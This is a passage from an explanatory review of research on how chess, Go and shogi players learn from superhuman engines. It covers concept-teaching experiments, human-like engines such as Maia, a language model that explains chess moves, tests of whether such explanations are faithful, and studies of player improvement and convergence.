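| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which is what 7 out of 16 would give.) The players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

One puzzle shows how subtle the material was. The grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, then returns it to the grandmaster's square when Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved one step, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move.

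The score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept by linking it to ones people had already labelled, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. They admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common, so it's unclear exactly what the grandmaster learned, if anything.

Some of the world's best players nearly doubled their success rate after the lesson, but the study had no control group, so the lesson may not have caused the improvement. No player solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, or after studying random positions instead, although the study made the latter comparison when it taught networks. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues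 raise both possibilities, and reply to the second that players at this level routinely look for unusual moves. That doesn't rule it out, because someone who has just seen a dozen natural moves fail has good reason to distrust the next one.

The numbers are also small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which is too low for results this mixed. The usual calculation would give at least 0.3, making the gain much less certain. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one, in which players could also try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. The experiment didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas later or won more games with them.

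### Do people pass on what a machine has shown them?

Ideas that a few champions learn from a machine will spread only if other people copy them. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, using a planning task that anyone can learn in a few minutes. The player sees six locations connected by arrows, with two arrows leading out of each. Following an arrow wins or loses a fixed number of points (−100, −20, +20 or +140). The player has 15 seconds to choose eight moves that score as many points as possible.

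People tend to stop considering a path once they see a large loss on it, even if a larger gain follows. The researchers built an algorithm with the opposite bias and tuned it to score about as well as a person overall. They then arranged players in chains of eight, where each player watched the previous player's path before choosing one. Each of 800 networks had one all-human chain and one in which the algorithm played second. The algorithm copied the previous player's path if its own scored worse. The 177 people, recruited online, didn't know whether they were watching a person or a machine.

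In half of the networks, avoiding large losses was a bad strategy. In these networks, the player directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected. The next player scored about 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players showed no gain. When people learned only from each other, scores rose by about 4 points with each new player, so it would take them about eight players to match the gain of the algorithm's immediate successor.

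Participants copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's paths than from human paths with the same score. Distrust of machines can't explain the difference, since they didn't know which paths came from the algorithm. They also copied less from human paths that contained large losses. It seems that people dropped the moves that looked wrong to them, which were often the ones that made the path good.

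AlphaZero's sacrifices also involve a visible loss now and a gain later, so they might be equally hard to pass on. But chess players study a position for much longer than 15 seconds, and they can return to the engine whenever they like. Brinkmann and colleagues simulated conditions closer to these by scattering algorithms throughout the chains, and in the simulation the improvement could last. Their experiment therefore raises more concern about knowledge that people get from a machine once and then pass on without it.

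### Engines that play like people

Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they expected AlphaZero's ideas to be just within their reach. Most players are much weaker and would learn more from a teacher who knows what mistakes they are likely to make. Weakening a strong engine doesn't produce such a teacher. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared people's moves with those of Stockfish at different search depths. Stockfish matched human moves more often when it looked one turn ahead than when it looked five ahead, but it matched them most often when it looked 15 ahead. At shallow depths it loses more games, but its moves are no more typical of weak players than of strong ones.

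The paper's alternative was Maia, an engine trained on human games to predict what a person at a given level will play, mistakes included. It plays without search. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the original Maia as nine separate networks for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Maia-2 replaced them with one network. *Playing Dumb* (2026) reports that Maia-2 takes as input the position and each player's rating group, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The rating group changes which features of the position the network responds to, so the same position can produce a beginner's move or a strong club player's.

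Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (2026), predicts the exact human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. That rate is high given that a typical position offers about 35 legal moves. No predictor could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that scoring single moves misses this variation altogether. According to *Matilda* (2026), the Go engine KataGo has a network that predicts human moves based on the player's strength and the era.

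A coach would like to predict the moves of a particular pupil rather than those of the average player at her level. *Matilda* reports that retraining Maia on one person's games improves its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but that this takes at least 5,000 games and doesn't work with 1,000. A newer version, Maia4All, needs far fewer of the pupil's games because it starts from the known players she most resembles.

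Another engine, Allie, also learned from people how long to think and when to resign. It searches longer in positions where a person would think longer. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested it online against players rated from 1000 to 2600 and found that its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. The weaker side should score about 43% at that gap, so Allie is a well-matched practice opponent at almost any level.

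Maia could also help a coach choose what to teach. The coach could use it with Stockfish to look for positions where a player rated 1500 will probably make a mistake and a player rated 1900 won't. However, the published percentages measure how well these engines predict people's moves, not whether such lessons help players avoid mistakes.

The best move can also be unhelpful to a person who can't follow it up correctly. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studied team chess, in which a strong engine shares one side with a much weaker partner. Ordinary engines were poor team-mates because they aren't designed to account for a partner. Engines that were designed to do so beat AlphaZero-based engines in team play, despite being weaker on their own. The weaker partners were also engines, so nobody knows how much a human would benefit. The principle still makes sense for advice, since a club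 player may do better with the second-best plan if the best one works only when every later move is precise.

### Explanations in words

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write the explanations that engines don't give, but they used to be weak at chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, to its authors' knowledge, no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models from February 2026 play each other and found large differences between them, mostly in how well they played after the opening. Its ratings can't be compared with human ratings.

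Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen made that verdict outdated in October 2026 with *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. The paper introduces QUEEN, which plays about as well as a typical grandmaster in online blitz. The researchers connected a Leela network, which plays chess but can't produce text, to a small language model with little knowledge of chess. They trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could check, first about where the pieces are, then about legal moves, and finally about the position after up to eight further moves. They then trained QUEEN on 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's general language models.

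It then improved by a process similar to AlphaZero's self-play training, but with text in place of numbers.

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It writes an explanation of each of the three resulting positions.
3. Another language model merges these into a new explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
4. The researchers throw the new explanation away if it is illegal or worse than the old one by Stockfish's judgement, and train QUEEN on the rest.

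Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697. An early version without the Leela network lost every game, so most of the chess knowledge comes from the engine. The borrowed explanations mattered less. In a separate run, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with template sentences built from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation rules, and QUEEN played better over the four rounds they reported.

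The ratings below come from 32 games per model and use the Lichess blitz scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730, so they aren't comparable with Carlsen's 2882. The middle columns give results on 1,000 puzzles, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more. For the last column, GPT-5.6-Sol graded how well each explanation used chess ideas such as forks and pins.

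| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in the whole line | Use of chess ideas, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

QUEEN is by far the best player in the table but gets the lowest grade for its use of chess ideas. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to invented motifs. If QUEEN describes a fork that isn't there, for example, the merging step can carry the error into the next round of training. Nearly a third of its lines on the puzzles also contain a mistake. A learner could mostly trust its choice of move but would have to check the reasons. The grades deserve some suspicion, since GPT-5.6-Sol gave the highest one to its own explanations and no human player was asked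 to grade them.

### Do the explanations give the real reasons?

An explanation can be fluent, and even correct, without reflecting how the program chose its move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on 200 endgame puzzles. She had language models choose a move and explain it, deleted every mention of the move from the explanation, and asked a model to guess the move from the board and the remaining text. If the text contains the real reasons for the move, it should help the model guess it.

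The edited explanations hardly helped. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B guessed the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation, and 68% when the move was left in the text. GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the explanations, guessed its own moves from the edited text 38% to 40% of the time, but it recovered the puzzle's correct solution from that text less than 10% of the time.

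Correct terminology did not guarantee a correct move either. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a suitable motif made the chosen move easier to guess, but the move was right slightly less often. Parfenova also gave a model plausible but irrelevant explanations taken from other puzzles. In two of three explanation styles, the correct move was then among the model's top three choices less often, by 16 to 18 percentage points.

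These results provide little evidence about the newest systems. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 8% of the puzzles and suggested an illegal or unreadable move about half the time, so there may have been no good reasons for its explanations to convey. The test measures only whether the text carries information about the move. As Parfenova points out, it doesn't reveal what happens inside a model.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies the Leela network's top move and produces a made-up explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the test would not detect whether QUEEN chooses a move in some other way and justifies it afterwards.

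A made-up reason can still be useful to a learner. Human teachers also explain moves they found by instinct, and an explanation helps if it leads the pupil to the right move next time. Commentary also has to concentrate on the moves that need explaining. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) found that GPT-5, when commenting on whole games, wrote two or three sentences about every move, whether it was routine or a critical sacrifice. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) instead describes only the important branches of an engine's plan and measures how well a player can follow the plan from the description. That comes closer to testing whether an explanation teaches anything than asking a language model to grade the prose.

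## Have human experts become better players?

Four grandmasters nearly doubled their score on AlphaZero's puzzles after one lesson, but nobody checked whether they then won more games. Professionals have trained with engines for decades, and databases hold most of the moves from their serious games, so researchers can look for improvement in those records. Once Go professionals could run superhuman engines at home, they improved quickly, mainly in the first part of the game. The world's best chess players improved slowly from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, and neural-network engines have not produced a visible gain since.

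### Scoring a human move

Ratings measure players only against each other, so they would not show an improvement that everyone shared. Researchers instead have a strong engine evaluate the position after the human's move and after the engine's own choice, and treat the difference as a measure of how much worse the human's move was. In chess, the usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn.

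Centipawns mislead when one side is far ahead. Losing two pawns' worth of advantage in a level position is a blunder, while a player who is eight pawns up can do it and still win easily. Lichess therefore converts the evaluation into a chance of winning:

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Here c is the evaluation in centipawns and W is the chance of winning in percent. A fall in c from 0 to −200 lowers W by about 18 percentage points, while a fall from +800 to +600 lowers it by about 5. Lichess calculates accuracy from these losses, and 100% means every move was as good as the engine's. Go engines already report a chance of winning, so Go researchers subtract without converting.

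The obvious weakness is that players learn from the same engines that are used to judge their moves. If a professional spends a year memorising an engine's opening moves, her play will match the engine's more often, whether or not it has improved. Engines are so much stronger than people that their choices are usually good evidence of which moves are better, but those choices can vary between training runs, as when AlphaZero's runs converged on different replies to the same opening. Measuring how much worse a move is than the engine's choice, by the engine's evaluation, is safer than counting matches, because a move that is almost as good is barely penalised. It also helps to check whether players whose moves become more like the engine's start winning more.

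Another weakness of accuracy as a measure is that players make more errors in harder positions. A chess player who trades off most of the pieces and agrees to a quick draw can score very high accuracy without solving a difficult problem. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled a Go position is. They used KataGo to forecast who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together in the forecast. Repeating this many times gives a network of dependencies, and a position scores high if one move can affect many groups at once.

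In evenly balanced positions, people made more errors as the number of fights increased, while the engines' error rates seemed to stay low. Professional games have also become more entangled. The rise began after 2008, was steepest between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off. A professional who makes as many errors today as in 2010 may therefore have improved, because her positions are harder.

### When the machines were weaker than the masters

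Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, when they played like amateurs at best. They were almost impossible to get in the Soviet Union until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. Against a previously equal opponent, a player with that gain would expect to score 51.6 points in 100 games instead of 50. The estimate covers all players who lived where the machines were on sale, including those who never bought one, so the benefit to users was probably larger. Western players pulled ahead between 1977 and 1989, and Soviet players caught up afterwards.

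Much else changed in the Soviet Union after 1989, so the timing alone isn't conclusive. A comparison of players within the same region and year is more convincing. Players weaker than the best machine on sale gained, while stronger players gained little or nothing. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more, which suggests that they were using computers in place of human opponents who were hard to find. The evidence from the moves themselves is weaker, because average centipawn loss fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

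Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, counting the worst tenth of moves as blunders. Computers don't make mistakes because they are tired or lose concentration, so people who trained with them had less practice at punishing such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program should occasionally blunder on purpose. Engines like Maia, which imitate the mistakes of players at a given level, now come close to doing this.

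### Four decades of elite chess

For each year from 1985 to 2021, Bilalić and colleagues selected the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 highest-rated under the age of 20 and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade these players' tournament games, excluding rapid and blitz. They left out the first ten moves, which players at this level mostly know by heart, and everything after move 60. The remaining sample contained more than 11.6 million moves, half of them by the opponents.

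| Group | Correlation between accuracy and the strength of the best available engine | Sudden change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.75 | None |
| Top 20 under 20 | 0.57 | About 1999 |
| Top 20 over 65 | 0.52 | Mid-2010s |

The top 20 chess players started to improve in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose by only about 2%. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than 8% over the same years, but it covered only world champions and their opponents.

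A correlation of 0.75 doesn't establish a cause, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. Home computers, game databases, the internet and strong engines all reached chess players at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated in these data. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for the effect of the 1990s engines largely circumstantial.

The preregistered prediction was that the top players and the juniors would benefit more than the seniors. The juniors did improve sharply in the late 1990s, but the over-65s were the only group to improve in the late 2010s. The seniors' improvement may not mean much, because it began before the neural-network engines appeared. Many of the best seniors also played little in the early years, so their improvement could simply reflect more reliable data.

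The finding that neural networks made no difference to the best players is also weaker than it sounds, because the data include only about two ordinary years in which a benefit could have shown up. Leela Chess Zero appeared in 2018, Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, and the data end in 2021. In the last two years of the data, the quality of play fell noticeably among both the top players and the juniors. The pandemic had moved many tournaments online, where people play worse, and shorter time limits had become common.

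### A jump in Go

Go professionals had nothing like the chess players' long apprenticeship. The best Go programs before AlphaGo were far too weak to teach them, and DeepMind published AlphaGo's games but not the program. In February 2017 a free program called Leela added neural networks similar to AlphaGo's. Its successor, Leela Zero, followed the design of AlphaGo Zero and became a standard training tool. (Leela Chess Zero later adapted it to chess.)

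In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before the release of an AI Go program in February 2017, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a drop of about 30%. The improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first few months but reached about 1.3 points by the end of 2019.

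Errors that lowered a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points became a third less common in these opening moves, and the worst mistake in each game became about a fifth smaller. Professionals also chose the engine's top-rated move more often. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the players learned from the engines. Memorisation would also produce these changes, so the results of games matter. Players under 27, who learned the most, won 53.1% of their games against older players before the release and 58.5% afterwards. Accounting for other differences between the players reduces the gain to 2.4 percentage points. The young players' new moves apparently helped them against human opponents too.

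Weaker programs had no such effect. A new version of the Go program Crazy Stone came out in 2015 and played at the level of a good amateur, but professional play didn't improve after its release. Similarly, the chess computers helped only the players they could beat.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analyzes 1.3 million moves from whole games played by 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. It compares their moves before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, in the 19 months between that match and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after the release. The professionals' moves hardly improved during those 19 months. For most of that time they could study AlphaGo's games but couldn't consult a program like it, although Leela was available for the last eight months. Their moves improved markedly after Leela Zero's release.

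Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. "Reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displays, which is a few candidate moves, a chance of winning for each, and the moves it predicts will follow. A simpler explanation is that professionals improved because they could check their own games with an engine. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said that before the engines, players replayed a game together and argued about which moves were mistakes. Once the engine could show how much each move had hurt the player's position, he said, these discussions became almost meaningless.

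The improvement was confined to each player's first 50 moves or so. The professionals of 2018 to 2020 did no better than those of 2014 and 2015 between about their 51st and 140th moves, even though the engine's advantage was largest around the early middle game. Choi and colleagues similarly report that young players' gains exceeded older players' by 0.20 points a move in the first 30 moves of the game, but by only 0.05 when averaged over the first 180. This implies a difference of about 0.02 points a move from move 31 to move 180.

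That pattern makes sense if an engine supplies moves and numbers but no general reasons. Players can look up and memorize the best moves for opening positions, which recur often, but middle-game positions almost never repeat, so there they need ideas that carry over to new positions. A more hopeful explanation is that middle-game skill may have risen while the positions got harder, leaving the average error per move about the same. Cerioli and colleagues' finding that modern professionals play in more entangled positions suggests this possibility.

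### Players without engines

All these before-and-after comparisons are limited because players got access to the engines at about the same time. Shin and colleagues got around this by using military service in South Korea, where men must serve for 18 to 24 months. Some professionals were serving, without access to AI programs, when Leela Zero appeared. The quality of play improved significantly among professionals who had access and did not improve among those who lacked it.

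This makes it hard to argue that Korean professionals were all getting better anyway. But besides lacking the engine, soldiers presumably had less time to practise and less contact with other professionals. Choi and colleagues had no comparable group, so they could only compare players who probably used engines heavily with players who probably used them less. They found that Chinese and Korean professionals, who had more exposure to the new programs, improved more than Japanese ones.

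### Who gains most?

Young players gain more than older ones in nearly every comparison. In Choi and colleagues' data, professionals under 27 improved more than older ones by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move. Moves improved most in games between two young players.

The ages of new chess grandmasters support the same conclusion. Bobby Fischer earned the title in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until Judit Polgár beat it by two months in 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and in 2021 Abhimanyu Mishra lowered it by another three months. Nearly all of the drop came in about a decade, when home computers and the internet reached chess players. The superhuman engines of the next twenty years added little. But a record depends on a single exceptional child, and the title depends on results against other players. Falling ages therefore show that children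 catch up with adults sooner, which could happen even if the top players had not improved.

Which players benefit depends on how strong the machine is. Early chess computers could help only weaker players, so ratings spread out less in Western Europe during the 1980s than in the Soviet Union. Go engines were stronger than any human and helped players at every level. The loss from an opening move fell by up to 45% among the top tenth of professionals and up to 49% among the bottom fifth, so the weaker players gained only slightly on the stronger ones.

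*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2024) examines age over a longer period, using nearly 89,000 professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019. It divides them into a period when players learned from books and experience, a database period from 1990, and a period of superhuman programs from 2013. Shogi suits this kind of study because professionals rarely drop out. Only about four players a year win promotion from the training league, which expels anyone who hasn't qualified by the age of 26. Of 301 professionals, only seven retired before 45 because of poor results.

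The measure of innate ability is the age at which a player turned professional. Players who turned professional at 22 won about half their games, and those who did so at 26 won slightly under 40%. Everyone who held the Meijin title in these years had turned professional as a teenager. The measure is crude, since an early start or a good teacher would also lead to an early debut.

After superhuman programs arrived, this head start mattered less, so players of the same age became more evenly matched. Winning rates had always declined from the age of about 20, but the decline became faster, widening the gap between young and old. Only players who had turned professional early declined faster. Perhaps talent used to protect the best players into middle age, and now younger rivals can prepare with a program that is better than any of them. Akira Watanabe, a leading professional who uses these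 programs heavily, said that new standard moves used to take about ten years to establish and now take a day.

Yamamura and Hayashi also report that the steeper decline leads players to retire earlier, partly because the rules require professionals to leave if their winning rate stays extremely low for several years. Since one player's win is another's loss, the study shows which players improved relative to others, but not whether shogi professionals as a group play better than before.

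### Why did Go jump when elite chess did not?

The best-supported explanation is that chess players already had strong engines. On a Swedish rating list, the best publicly available program matched the world's best players sometime between 2002 and 2006. By the time neural networks arrived, engines were about 700 points ahead, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that neural networks initially added less than 30. When an engine is already far stronger than the players who learn from it, a small improvement probably doesn't make it much more useful to them. In Go, by contrast, programs went from about 1,800 rating points below the best professionals to well above them in roughly two years.

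This would also explain why elite chess improved gradually. Chess programs took more than two decades to progress from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest, while Go programs passed every professional almost at once. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since the top 20 chess players began to improve in the mid-1990s, several years before any program on sale could match them. Databases and the internet may explain this early improvement.

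Bilalić and colleagues also suggest a ceiling effect. Some elite players have averaged 97% accuracy over a whole year, which leaves little room for a higher score. But this ceiling reflects the limits of the scale more than the limits of the players. The last 3 percentage points contain most of the difference between a world champion and an engine that would beat him in nearly every game. Grandmasters who start a fast game with an extra knight still usually lose to Leela, so they have plenty left to learn. Ordinary tournament games don't test those missing skills often enough to change a player's average accuracy.

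Some of the contrast between Go and chess comes from which moves the researchers counted. The main Go result covers only the first 30 moves, 15 by each player, where professionals can memorise what the engine recommends. The chess study excluded each player's first ten moves because they can be memorised. If chess players also learned mostly in the opening, the study would have missed much of their improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Korean Go professionals' moves improved up to about the 50th by each player, well beyond where a similar cut would fall. A fair comparison would measure the same stages in both games, but nobody seems to have made one.

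Finally, chess players may choose inferior moves on purpose. If both players have prepared with the same engine, its first choice is the move the opponent is most likely to have studied, and a slightly worse one may be a move he hasn't prepared for. The direct loss from doing this is too small to hide a gain like the one in Go. By Lichess's formula, giving up a fifth of a pawn in a level position lowers a player's winning chances by about 2 percentage points, so doing it twice in 40 moves adds only 0.1 points to the average loss per move.

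The indirect loss of accuracy could be larger, because a surprising move can lead to a position where both players make more mistakes. Magnus Carlsen is a possible example. He called AlphaZero his hero and began sacrificing material for long-term activity, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, a record at the elite level. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak of 2012 and 2013. One player's results prove little, but Bilalić and colleagues also graded the opponents' moves, so researchers could use the same data to check whether opponents make more mistakes after a deliberate second-best move.

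## Do people who learn from the same machine begin to play alike?

In Go, professionals who train with engines now play more alike in the corners of the board, where players have always memorised the most, but they also depart from earlier games sooner than they used to. World championship chess players draw about as often as they did in the 1980s, even though shared preparation ought to produce more draws.

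### More new moves in Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the novelty of professional games using 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. For each game, they looked for the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

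The point at which a new game first differs from every recorded game should come a little later each year, because the stock of past games keeps growing. Over the long term, it did. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017, the trend reversed sharply, and new games began to differ from past ones earlier.

The new moves also improved. Before the engines, by KataGo's estimate, a novel move reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the engines arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.09 points worse than familiar ones.

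Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether players had simply memorised new moves that an engine showed them. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still became better and more novel. They also added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before the engines' arrival, so that an idea from those games would no longer count as new when a person played it. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

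These tests make wholesale copying of KataGo unlikely, but players could still have copied many moves without being detected. At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 games, and professionals study many other positions. A move that differs from KataGo's choice may also have come from another engine, such as Leela Zero. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the engines caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play.

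### Fewer different ones

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves that the two players make alternately in one corner. Many such patterns are joseki, the standard corner sequences.

Diversity here means how evenly the players spread their choices among the available patterns. For some 15 years before the engines, the four most popular patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total. After the first strong program came out in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used an index that economists apply to market concentration:

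H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one pattern's share of the total. If players used 20 patterns equally often, each share would be 0.05 and H would be 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. In general, 1/H is the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration. H rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

The most popular patterns also changed. The top pattern of the engine years had hardly ever appeared before 2017, but it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. By an engine's evaluation, the new patterns are better because they leave the two players closer to equal chances, as a standard sequence should.

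The best players converged most. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten made up about 4% and 2.5%. Choi and colleagues think stronger players learn more from an engine because they can work out why its moves are good. Stronger players also face opponents who will punish a slightly unfair exchange, so they have more reason to avoid one. The study can't separate these explanations. It also has no comparison group of players without engines, but the figures were steady before 2017, so a coincidence is unlikely.

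### How novelty can rise while variety falls

An invented example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose eight professional games in 2015 contain eight different corner patterns, all decades old. Each game matches some earlier game for its first 12 moves, then differs from every earlier game from move 13.

By 2018, the players have learned a new pattern from their engines. It begins on move 7 and appears in six of that year's eight games. In the earliest of the six, move 7 is new. The other five repeat that move, but so few recorded games contain it that each of the five differs from all earlier games by move 9. The remaining two games both follow one old pattern and, as before, first differ from earlier games on move 13.

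| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Different corner patterns in eight games | 8 | 2 |
| Average move on which a game becomes new | 13 | 9.75 |
| Concentration index H | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Equivalent number of equally popular patterns | 8 | 1.6 |

Novelty is how much a game differs from past games, while diversity is how much the games of a single year differ from each other. When most players adopt the same new idea, novelty rises and diversity falls.

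The example also implies that novelty will fade once many recorded games contain the new pattern, unless someone keeps finding new ones. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, which is rather early to tell whether this will happen. It would also be useful to know how many of their novel moves fall inside or just after the corner patterns that the engines made popular. If most do, the two studies are largely measuring the same event.

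### Four centuries of Go openings

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers a much longer period, using 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024. Beheim mostly analyzes only the first two moves, one by each player. Players tried just 256 different pairs of first moves, and eight of those pairs account for 90% of the games.

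Beheim measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. The figure jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. He calls this burst of change brief and historically modest. In the 1930s, young professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru had brought many radically new openings into the game, most of which had disappeared by the 1990s. No change that large has happened since 2016. The main families of openings are still the ones players established during the 20th century.

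Beheim also found that openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and became moderately more varied afterwards. That seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but the first two moves don't show what happens later in a corner, including the engines' early corner invasion. A professional can put her first stone where she would have put it in 2010 and then play a completely different sequence around it. Beheim's results agree with Choi and colleagues when he follows games to their seventh move. One very popular family, in which both players begin on the fourth line from each edge of a corner, had fewer common continuations in the engine years than in the internet years before them.

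The long record also shows that players can become more alike without a machine. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the most respected players of the century, called a particular eighth move poor. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable winning rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Variety since the Second World War was highest in the early 1980s, when players formed many small groups and there were about half as many of them as now. It fell as the groups merged into a few large ones. These are correlations over a handful of periods, but they suggest that an engine influences players much as a famous master used to, except that every professional can consult it on every move.

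### A change in style that began before AlphaGo

Players can also become alike in ways that you couldn't see from a list of their openings. Modern Go professionals score close to Leela Zero on Cerioli and colleagues' measure of entanglement, which is how much a position's unresolved fights depend on each other. Leela Zero scores only slightly higher in the middle of the game.

Greater skill alone doesn't explain this. Among players of different ranks, entanglement falls as skill rises, because beginners' games are full of messy local fights. Professionals also haven't copied the engines' simplest habits. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play far from the previous stone and rarely in contact with the opponent's stones, while professionals since 2016 have played slightly closer to the previous stone and more often in contact than their predecessors did.

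In their abstract, Cerioli and colleagues link the rise in professionals' entanglement to AlphaGo, although the rise began earlier, after 2008. They point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. These programs are an unlikely cause, since even the stronger Crazy Stone of 2015 had no visible effect on the quality of professional play. The internet may have started the rise instead, since Beheim found that openings were already changing faster after it arrived. AlphaGo and its successors may well have added to the trend, but about 150 games in each four-year period are too few to show how much.

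An average also can't show whether players have become more like each other, since every professional might now play entangled games in a different way. Brinkmann and colleagues cite more direct evidence that players are converging on the machine's moves. It comes from other researchers, who replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose the same move as the human. Agreement rose over the centuries and has climbed steeply since 2017.

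### How chess players prepare with engines

In Go, a player who memorises a corner pattern still has most of the game left to play. By move 21, 99% of the games in Shin and colleagues' data no longer matched any earlier game on record. In chess, memorised moves can last well into the middle of the game. Players have always studied openings, but before engines, an idea was only as good as the human analysis behind it, and a clever opponent might refute it at the board.

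1. The player and a team of assistants, called seconds, search a database for the openings an opponent plays and the positions he handles badly.
2. They pick a promising position and leave a strong engine running on it. The engine lists the best moves with their evaluations.
3. They do the same for each reply the opponent might choose, then go a move deeper, and save everything in a file.
4. They look for places where the opponent would have to find several difficult moves in a row.
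5. Shortly before the game, the player memorises the part of the file most likely to come up.

Engines have made good analysis easy to produce, so memory is now the main limit on how much of it a player can use. If the opponent has three sensible replies at every turn, a file that covers his next ten moves has to deal with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines. Many of these lead to the same positions and others are too unlikely to prepare for, but the rest can still be far more than anyone can remember.

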